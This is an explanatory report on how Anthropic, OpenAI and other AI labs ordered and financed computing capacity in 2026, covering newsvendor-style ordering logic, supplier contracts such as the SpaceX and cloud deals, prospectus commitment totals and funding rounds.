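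Reports of the October call disagree about whether TSMC expects the shortage to worsen. 박 wrote that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, quoted Wei as saying he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders as fast as TSMC expanded. TSMC has announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, but doesn't expect volume production there until the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*.

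TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of that growth must have come from better chips and from factories making AI chips in place of other products. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, rose 20% while its revenue from smartphone chips fell 4%.

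### Buying capacity that others already use

AI companies can outbid other users for existing data centres as well as for wafers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were using only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range depends mostly on how long chips take to enter service after they are sold.

A lab that can pay enough doesn't have to wait for a new factory. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from SpaceX within weeks of agreeing to rent it, possibly at a large premium. The hourly price of GPUs rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

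There is less for sale than the percentages suggest. Long-term contracts tie up much of the remaining compute, and Google and Meta use a good deal of it in their own businesses. Outbidding also moves chips between users without adding any, so it can help one lab but not every lab at once. Epoch AI illustrates how long this could last with two leading labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. After t years their share would be

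20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

or about 36% after two years and 84% after five. Well before they reached 100%, their growth would have to slow towards that of the chip factories.

A lab can therefore order compute years ahead at a lower price, or wait until customers arrive and pay more for whatever it can find.

### The newsvendor rule

A newspaper seller has to buy the day's copies before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and each customer who finds the stand empty is a lost sale. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and its solution is a useful starting point for a lab deciding how much compute to order.

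Let u be the margin the lab loses for each unit of demand it can't serve, o the cost of each unit it buys and doesn't use, and F the probability that demand turns out below its capacity. One more unit of capacity earns u if demand is high enough to use it and costs o if it isn't. The lab should keep adding units until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − F) × u = F × o

F = u ÷ (u + o)

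As an illustration, a hypothetical lab is ordering capacity to serve customers two years from now. It will pay $12 billion per gigawatt per year, whether or not it uses the capacity, which is within the rough range of $10 billion to $15 billion that Amodei has given. It thinks demand is as likely to be above 4 gigawatts as below, with a one-in-six chance of exceeding 8 gigawatts and a one-in-six chance of being under 2.

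Suppose first that a gigawatt in use brings in $36 billion. Being a gigawatt short costs the lab $24 billion in margin, so

F = 24 ÷ (24 + 12) = 67%

and the lab should order enough to cover demand with a probability of 67%. If demand follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that comes to 5.4 gigawatts. If the price of AI services halves, a gigawatt brings in $18 billion and the margin is only $6 billion:

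F = 6 ÷ (6 + 12) = 33%

The order falls to 3.0 gigawatts, although the demand forecast hasn't changed. At the higher price, the lab accepts a one-in-three chance of running short, so a shortage doesn't prove that it ordered badly.

In this simple version, F equals the gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute. Amodei has similarly described margins as "the buffer between buying too much and buying too little".

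### What raises or lowers the order

The table uses the same demand forecast and changes one cost at a time relative to the higher-price case. Dollar amounts are per gigawatt.

| Case | Cost of being short | Cost of unused capacity | Target probability | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price | $6 billion | $12 billion | 33% | 3.0 GW |
| Higher price | $24 billion | $12 billion | 67% | 5.4 GW |
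| Unused capacity may bankrupt the lab | $24 billion | $36 billion | 40% | 3.4 GW |
| Some customers never come back | $36 billion | $12 billion | 75% | 6.4 GW |
| Research recovers half the cost of spare chips | $24 billion | $6 billion | 80% | 7.2 GW |
| Lab can rent at short notice for $24 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion | 50% | 4.0 GW |

Tripling the cost of unused capacity is a crude way to represent the risk of bankruptcy. A lab can usually absorb a small surplus, but a large surplus could bankrupt it and eliminate all its later profits. A more careful lab would calculate the most it could pay if revenue fell far short of its forecast, and never commit to more than that.

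Losing a customer can cost more than one year's margin, because a software company that moves its product to a competitor's model may stay there and take several years of revenue with it.

Unlike unsold newspapers, which are useless the next morning, spare accelerators can run experiments. This raises the order more than anything else in the table. But extra research becomes less valuable as a lab does more of it, and experiments don't bring in immediate revenue. A lab benefits from research on spare chips only if it has the cash to keep paying for them until the research leads to something it can sell.

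Renting chips at short notice makes a shortage less costly, so a lab can order less in advance. But in a boom, every lab is looking for chips at once and prices rise. In a slump, they would all be trying to rent out their surplus, and few would find customers. The table also leaves out a lab's ability to change demand by releasing a better model or lowering its prices.

### Amodei's argument for ordering less

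In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei thought AI might match "a country of geniuses" within one to three years. Patel reasoned that someone who believed this should want the largest data centre available.

Amodei answered that he was much surer about the technology than about when it would bring in money. Even if a model invented a cure for a disease, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it approved. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, or possibly as many as five. Payments on a data centre begin when it opens, whether or not the revenue has arrived.

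Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. Another year of such growth would take it to $100 billion, and a second year, ending in December 2027, to $1 trillion. Amodei imagined committing to $1 trillion of compute a year on that basis, or $5 trillion over five years. He said there was "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" if revenue then reached only $800 billion.

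A small error in the growth rate would do much more damage than that. At fivefold growth, revenue would be

$10 billion × 5 × 5 = $250 billion

by the end of 2027, a quarter of the bill for compute. If tenfold growth arrived a year late, it would be $100 billion, or a tenth.

The example is extreme because the lab commits all of its best-case revenue to compute. With $300 billion a year of compute, a figure Amodei also mentioned, fivefold growth would leave revenue $50 billion short of the compute bill, before other costs, and investors might cover that. Amodei's argument is strong against ordering for the best case, but it doesn't show how much less a lab should order.

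Amodei also gave a simplified account of what happens to spare capacity. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for research and half for customers, which supports $150 billion of revenue and leaves a $50 billion profit. If demand is higher than expected, the lab moves chips from research to customers and profits rise. If demand is lower, the reverse happens. By these figures the lab breaks even when customers use a third of its compute, so it can overestimate demand by half without losing money. It would lose money if it planned for tenfold growth and demand grew only fivefold, because it would have overestimated demand by a factor of two.

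Patel objected that a lab with brilliant AI researchers could use any amount of spare compute to develop better AI, and that a competitor might buy the trillion dollars' worth of compute. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain. But raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion increases it only 1.4-fold, and he thought the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. They disagreed about how fast the returns to research diminish. The answer greatly affects how much compute to order, but neither could settle it with data.

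### OpenAI's argument for ordering early

A month earlier, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, had made the opposite case, writing that securing compute "requires commitments made years in advance". Friar and Altman both argued that more compute would bring in more revenue, so in newsvendor terms they thought the cost of being short was very high.

Friar also said that OpenAI keeps the cost of unused capacity down by renting from partners instead of owning, seeking flexible contracts, and committing capital in stages as it sees real demand. If this works, OpenAI can order more than Anthropic without taking more risk, because it can stop before it has paid for everything.

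Committing in stages helps only if the lab learns about demand before the money is due. Electrical transformers take two and a half years to arrive, so somebody has to commit well before the customers appear. If OpenAI keeps the right to withdraw, its suppliers carry the risk that demand falls short and will presumably charge for it. If it doesn't, OpenAI has less flexibility than Friar suggests.

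Amodei and Friar agree that a lab has to order capacity before it knows the demand and will sometimes order too much or too little, but they disagree about which mistake is worse. Amodei said that some unnamed competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand their risks. Neither he nor Friar has published the probabilities or margins behind their companies' orders, so outsiders can't check whether either company followed its own reasoning.

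### What happened in 2026

Demand for Claude came in near the top of the range Amodei had considered. Annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion equals about $67 billion a year, and another quarter of 45% growth would raise that to about $97 billion. This is close to the tenfold path, and Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic's orders would not fully cover demand on that path.

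Anthropic ran short of computing capacity that spring. Axios reported in April that Amodei had signalled he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much. It also cited an analyst who warned that OpenAI was securing the best hardware and could leave Anthropic with worse.

Anthropic then bought quickly. In April alone it agreed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, and the SpaceX deal followed. Its spending on compute roughly tripled between the first and third quarters. A new data centre takes a year or two, so Anthropic did this partly by renting existing capacity. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the amended prospectus shows $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter, about half the company's third-quarter bill, at higher prices than its long-term contracts. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements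 at 90 days' notice from early 2027, before much of the replacement capacity arrives.

*AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to have 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, up from 1.4 the year before, and more than 15 in 2028. In April, OpenAI had expected Anthropic to reach only 3 or 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Parekh estimates that opening data centres a month early is worth $1.3 billion, which gives some idea of what the shortage was costing.

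The extra capacity did not end the limits on Claude use. Patience reported that in a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Part of the difference may come from how much work people give Claude and what their plans allow, since labs also use limits to price subscriptions. Ordering capacity also doesn't guarantee delivery. Lambda, one of Anthropic's smaller suppliers, missed a lease deadline, and Anthropic may cancel the contract.

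With hindsight, Anthropic ordered too little. In the first half of 2026, it took in more than $5 for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers, and at that margin the basic rule gives a target probability of at least 80%. But Anthropic had to place many of the orders for that period in 2025. The growth rates in its prospectus imply that its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only about $1.2 billion, roughly what it was then paying to serve its customers. With a margin near zero, the rule would have called for a very small order. Anthropic could reasonably have expected its margin to improve, but hardly by that much, so its caution looks more sensible judged by what it knew in 2025 than by its results a year later.

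OpenAI's larger orders helped it in the spring, when it had capacity to offer Anthropic's customers. They looked riskier in the autumn, when its revenue stopped growing for two months. If its fleet kept expanding, OpenAI had more chips for research, and less revenue to pay for them, than it had planned.

The year 2026 was a poor test of Amodei's main fear, because demand for AI rose so fast that SpaceX could rent out its spare chips in Memphis for billions of dollars. Overbuying was therefore cheap that year for a company with a willing tenant, but it would cost much more in a year when several labs had spare chips.

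Amodei still said in November that it was difficult to predict how much compute Anthropic would need, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). By then a wrong guess could cost the company far more than before. Patience puts Anthropic's compute payments due over the following 12 months at $70 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

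## What the labs have contracted to buy

By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $900 billion, nearly all for compute. In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast that it would spend $856 billion by the end of 2030. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI can revise its forecast and some of Anthropic's signed agreements run until 2045.

### How a capacity contract works

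Labs reserve capacity on hardware that other companies own. They can promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company over several years, or pay a monthly fee for particular machines, as Anthropic does at SpaceX's Colossus 1. They can also lease chips from one company and a building from another.

Labs usually start paying when the provider delivers. Providers deliver large orders in blocks, called tranches, so a lab that signs a $50 billion contract may owe nothing for the first year.

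In a take-or-pay contract, the lab pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it:

payment = the larger of (usage at contract prices) and (the agreed minimum)

If a contract's minimum is $10 billion and the lab uses $7 billion of computing, it pays the other $3 billion as a "true-up". If it uses $12 billion, it pays $12 billion. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon work roughly this way. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. The same applies to its Microsoft contract, except that Anthropic can also cancel capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered. So Anthropic bears the risk of too few customers, while Microsoft bears at least some of the risk that its data centres open late.

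Contracts for different parts of a data centre also vary in length. Anthropic leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom for five years, but some of its power and building agreements last 20, with annual price increases and no limit on the fuel costs it may have to cover (Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). A 20-year site could hold four generations of leased chips. Anthropic reserves the building early and chooses most of the chips later, so it can use the best hardware available when the building is ready. However, the long agreements mean it will still be paying for power in 2040 even if it needs less computing by then.

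### Obligations, targets and intentions

A company is bound to make the minimum payments in a contract it has signed, but it can change a spending target without anyone's permission. An announced partnership may be weaker still. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to use at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as those systems were put to use. Nvidia warned its shareholders that the letter might never lead to a final contract, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion instead.

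In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon (Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026)). It must spend at least $110 billion, or $11 billion a year. At the $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year that Amodei has mentioned, that minimum pays for about one gigawatt. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper, but Anthropic has clearly not committed to paying for all 5 gigawatts.

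### OpenAI after Microsoft's exclusivity

From 2019 OpenAI had to rent its computing from Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged this exclusivity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By then OpenAI had begun signing contracts with many other suppliers.

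| Supplier | Announced | What OpenAI agreed or planned to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | July 2025 | 4.5 GW of data-centre capacity, reportedly for $300 billion over about five years from 2027 |
| AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW of GPUs, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW of accelerators designed by OpenAI, by the end of 2029 |
| Microsoft | October 2025 | $250 billion of cloud services |
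| Amazon (AWS) | November 2025 and February 2026 | $38 billion over seven years, then another $100 billion over eight |
| SB Energy | January 2026 | A lease on a 1.2 GW data centre in Milam County, Texas |

Adding up these rows doesn't give OpenAI's total, because the same capacity can appear in more than one row. AMD and Broadcom supply chips, which need a building and power, while SB Energy supplies a building to house chips. If OpenAI puts its Broadcom chips in SB Energy's Milam County data centre, the same gigawatt appears in both rows.

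In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The $500 billion was an intention rather than a contract, and the name Stargate now covers a group of projects with different owners. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle rents them and installs Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity is also part of Stargate, so it overlaps with the $500 billion.

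The SB Energy lease brings OpenAI closer to running its own data centres, because OpenAI deals directly with the developer. OpenAI may save the margin a cloud company would charge, but it has to find the chips itself and bears the risk that they arrive before the power does.

### OpenAI's own chip

OpenAI designs the accelerators in the Broadcom deal, and Broadcom develops them and supplies the networking that links them. Reuters reported in February 2025 that TSMC would make OpenAI's first chip on a 3-nanometre process, and that the chip could both train and run models but would at first mainly run them.

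Inference is a sensible place for a lab to start designing its own chips. A training chip has to support whatever researchers try next, but a lab knows which models an inference chip will serve, so it can leave out features those models don't need and match the chip's memory to their size.

Industry sources told Reuters that designing one version of a chip for such an ambitious programme could cost $500 million, and perhaps twice that with the necessary software and other parts. That is small beside OpenAI's computing bill. If the chip made inference 20% cheaper, it would recoup $1 billion after replacing $5 billion of rented computing. The larger risk is that the chip arrives late or performs badly, since OpenAI would already have buildings set aside for it. Even a good chip would need factory capacity and memory from the same suppliers that serve Nvidia.

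### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

OpenAI's stated total has changed twice since late 2025. In October 2025, Altman said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts, with a total cost of ownership of about $1.4 trillion. In November he described the $1.4 trillion as commitments over the next eight years. The contracts with published or reported prices (Microsoft, Oracle and the first Amazon deal) came to $588 billion, or 42% of that total. Most of the rest must have been the estimated cost of capacity that OpenAI planned to build with chips from companies such as AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia.

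In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal, obtained by the Financial Times, put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. Part of this 43% increase may be a change of definition, since infrastructure may include items that the February figure left out (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

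| Date | Total | Period | Average per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | 8 years | $175 billion | Full cost of about 30 GW |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion | Compute |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion | Compute and infrastructure |

OpenAI presented the February figure as a moderation, but it may not have been a cut at all. Suppose spending starts at the $50 billion that Brockman gave for 2026 and grows at a steady rate until the eight-year total reaches $1.4 trillion. The growth rate is then about 34% a year, and the first five years account for only

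$50 billion × (1.344⁵ − 1) ÷ 0.344 ≈ $490 billion

That is less than the $600 billion. The actual path could be quite different. Altman's number also included the full cost of the hardware, even parts that OpenAI's partners might pay for. Still, when spending is growing, a five-year total will look small next to an eight-year one. On the same assumptions, the July forecast is well above the pace of the original plan.

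The July presentation also projected that revenue would rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. None of OpenAI's three totals shows how much it must pay if that growth doesn't happen.

### Anthropic's main suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus shows much more clearly what a lab owes. The company filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November, raising several figures each time. The table uses the latest figures.

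| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.6 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only for a serious breach |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only for a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $49.2 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Serious breach, or capacity not delivered |
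| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years | Depends on Nscale finding finance |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Six years | May cancel after a missed deadline |

Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum spending commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as of early November, averaged about $34 billion a year over the contracts. The commitment to Microsoft has grown the most in proportion. Anthropic announced a $30 billion purchase in November 2025, and the minimum rose by $4.3 billion in the last amendment alone, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

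Google designs TPUs with Broadcom's help and supplies them to Anthropic. Besides the cloud contract, Anthropic has agreed to take more TPU capacity from Google and other suppliers between 2028 and 2031, which it estimates will cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations because the final amount depends on prices, how much capacity arrives and where Anthropic puts it.

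Anthropic also leases chips for its Anthropic Direct data centres. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

### SpaceX as landlord

SpaceX began renting out its data centres in 2026 while its own AI unit was still training Grok models to compete with its tenants. Its first deal with Anthropic, in May, was worth nearly $45 billion, paid at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026)). The maximum had risen to $84.5 billion by September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), and to $120.5 billion by October. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which was due in December.

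SpaceX described the June version of the deal as covering about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. At the full monthly fee, that is

$1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 ÷ 730 hours ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 for the H100s that trained GPT-4.5. Many of SpaceX's chips are newer and faster, so the true premium is smaller than the price difference.

Anthropic was also paying for the right to cancel the agreements early. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. If either gives notice as early as possible, the agreements end in early April and at the end of May. Anthropic would then owe roughly $16 billion to $25 billion for the months from October 2026, depending on how fast the remaining capacity arrives and how the fee is split between the two agreements. That is at most about a fifth of the headline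 figure.

Musk wrote in May that the short commitment was SpaceX's "request, not Anthropic's". When the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, asked whether SpaceX should publish the agreements, the company replied that it didn't depend on them, because it could easily reassign the chips to other customers during a shortage or use them for its own models. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared that reply with later filings. In the third quarter, one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion. SpaceX could probably still have found other customers that autumn, but it would have needed them to take up a large amount of computing capacity.

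Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, though Musk said in November that Google wanted more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American startup, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029. Together, Anthropic, Google and Reflection would pay almost $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year, about three-quarters of it from Anthropic.

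This flexibility hurt Anthropic's results, which went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term compute, along with $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as it becomes available under long-term contracts.

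### Capacity that may not arrive

Some of that long-term capacity depends on companies that still have to build it. Lambda, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, agreed to supply Anthropic from a Texas site that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing (CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026)). Anthropic said in November that it didn't intend to use its right to cancel.

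Nscale, a London company, is to provide Anthropic with computing capacity in West Virginia, according to eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026). Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money. Anthropic's commitment to buy AMD chips also has conditions, including agreement on some of the prices and financing.

The 2 November filing lists arrangements worth $895.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic could still end, or an outside condition could still stop, arrangements worth $213.8 billion of that total. Neither applies to the remaining $682 billion or so. Almost all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, so Anthropic's obligations and its supply of computing power are much firmer for the coming year than for later years.

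### Why the reported totals differ

Within about six weeks, news reports gave at least six totals for Anthropic's commitments.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft seen by Reuters, September | Spending over a decade with six partners |
| At least $475 billion | October prospectus, Kahn's total | Future cloud purchases |
| $542–567 billion | October prospectus, Forlini's total | $417 billion of commitments plus the later TPU capacity |
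| Up to $750 billion | October prospectus, Kahn's total | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, with new Microsoft and Google purchases |

The October totals differ because Anthropic left its own total blank, so journalists added up the parts they could find. Global Data Center Hub warns that adding them up is risky because the filing's categories overlap. Reuters' figure, carried in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, also predates the last increase in the SpaceX deal.

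Forlini also dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right if the balances that Global Data Center Hub quotes are correct. On that date Anthropic had $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $50 billion of leases that hadn't started. Six months later the purchase commitments had grown to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion. Anthropic therefore took on most of these commitments in 2026, as its revenue rose sharply and it ran short of chips.

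The November totals are the best ones because Anthropic calculated them itself, but they may leave out most of the SpaceX deal. Of the $69.8 billion that the 2 November filing lists as due within a year, Cape Fear Advisors assigns $45.8 billion to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is about what Anthropic would owe SpaceX up to the earliest exit dates. A full year of SpaceX rent would be nearly twice as much. If the totals count SpaceX payments only up to those dates, $400 billion to $550 billion of the $900.9 billion is for things outside the table of main suppliers, presumably largely leased chips, buildings and power. The TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 would take the total past $1 trillion.

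The timing matters as much as the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion as due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest spread over the following 15 years. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, the payments average

($451.6 billion − $70.7 billion) ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year

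or 1.7 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, so that it could pay its bills even if demand disappointed. If it kept to that rule, even its pessimistic forecast must now have revenue rising a long way, unless it expects to pay part of the bill from money it has raised.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less than Anthropic has. As of June 2026, they had signed for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn, which would cover less than two months of the payments Anthropic owes over the following year. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to large customers that commit to minimum purchases for several years, much as its own suppliers do.

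### Companies that own their hardware

Google and Meta report most of their computing costs as capital spending, which covers things they buy and keep. At the start of 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, planned $175 billion to $185 billion in capital spending for the year, and Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

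At $180 billion a year, Alphabet would take about five years to spend the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has contracted to pay. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's payments also cover electricity and running the sites, and are spread over nearly two decades. The two figures also overlap, since part of Alphabet's spending buys the TPUs it rents to Anthropic.

A company that owns its chips takes the loss if demand falls or better hardware arrives, but it has more ways to use them, such as Meta's advertising systems or Google's cloud business. Even these companies, which have the most hardware, rent more when they can't build fast enough. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion for capacity through 2031, and Google's payments to SpaceX come to about $11 billion a year.

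### Using several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. OpenAI relied mostly on Nvidia until 2025 and is now adding chips from AMD and Amazon, as well as its own.

A lab that can use any of these chips can buy whichever is available, so no single supplier can delay its growth. It can also run each job on the chip that does it most cheaply. Credibly threatening to switch suppliers should help it negotiate lower prices, though in a shortage the supplier may have other buyers waiting.

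The cost of using several kinds of chip is mostly in the software, which Anthropic spent years building. Each kind needs its own low-level code, and engineers have to tune every new model for each one. A small lab might do better to have the same engineers work on one kind of chip.

More kinds of hardware also mean more places for faults. In September 2025 Anthropic explained why some of Claude's answers had got worse that summer. Engineers had misconfigured some TPU servers, so Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A separate fault in the TPU's compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, could make the model miss the most likely next token. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because the symptoms differed between platforms.

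A lab also cannot move everything at once. A large training run needs many similar chips with fast links between them, so spare Trainium chips in one state are little help to a run on GPUs in another.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Even with several suppliers, Anthropic still depends on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with it. All three also own shares in Anthropic and buy access to Claude. Anthropic warns that they could learn about its business and computing needs from the contracts and use this to plan their own strategy. Google, for example, almost certainly knows how many TPUs Anthropic expects to need in 2029.

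The shareholdings give the three companies a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but they don't remove the conflict. If Google has too few chips in 2027, it must choose between its own Gemini models and a customer in which it owns a minority stake. Its contract with Anthropic limits how far it can favour itself, but only for capacity it has already promised. Patience thinks the big cloud companies will have considerable influence over Anthropic's costs, and therefore its prices.

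SpaceX has fewer ties to Anthropic and can end the deal more easily. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) noted that Musk has publicly criticised Claude, but so far the rent seems to have mattered more. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. The monthly fee has since more than doubled, so moving would probably cost more now. Anthropic would have 90 days to move.

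## How the commitments are financed and who bears the risk

Anthropic's contracts require it to pay about $71 billion in the year from October 2026, slightly more than its customers would pay it in a year at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI's sales cover even less of its costs. Both companies need outside money to cover the gap, and how they raise it determines who loses money if demand is lower than expected.

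### What customers pay

Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

Anthropic's amended prospectus put third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion, slightly above the figure first reported, and compute and infrastructure took 58% of it, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026). *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, down from just over $2.

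Expensive short-term contracts could explain the whole increase. At the second quarter's ratio, the third-quarter bill would have been about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute at short notice. The filing says only that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than long-term compute, but a premium of about 50% would account for the difference if Anthropic used little short-term compute in the second quarter. In that case, the ratio should improve as cheaper capacity arrives.

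OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar of sales. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. OpenAI's losses were much larger, but the ratio means little because Anthropic was close to breaking even. Without its $2.0 billion donation-matching charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

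### Private funding rounds

Both labs have raised most of their outside money by selling new shares to private investors. The table shows the main rounds since late 2024.

| Lab | Date | Amount raised | Valuation including the new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
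| Anthropic | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |

The figures for OpenAI's latest funding round come from Anintent, a website that cites TechCrunch, and those for Anthropic's come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

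When a lab's valuation rises, it can raise more money by selling the same fraction of the company. Anthropic sold about 5.7% of itself for $3.5 billion in March 2025 and about 6.7% for $65 billion fourteen months later. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised a total of $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it.

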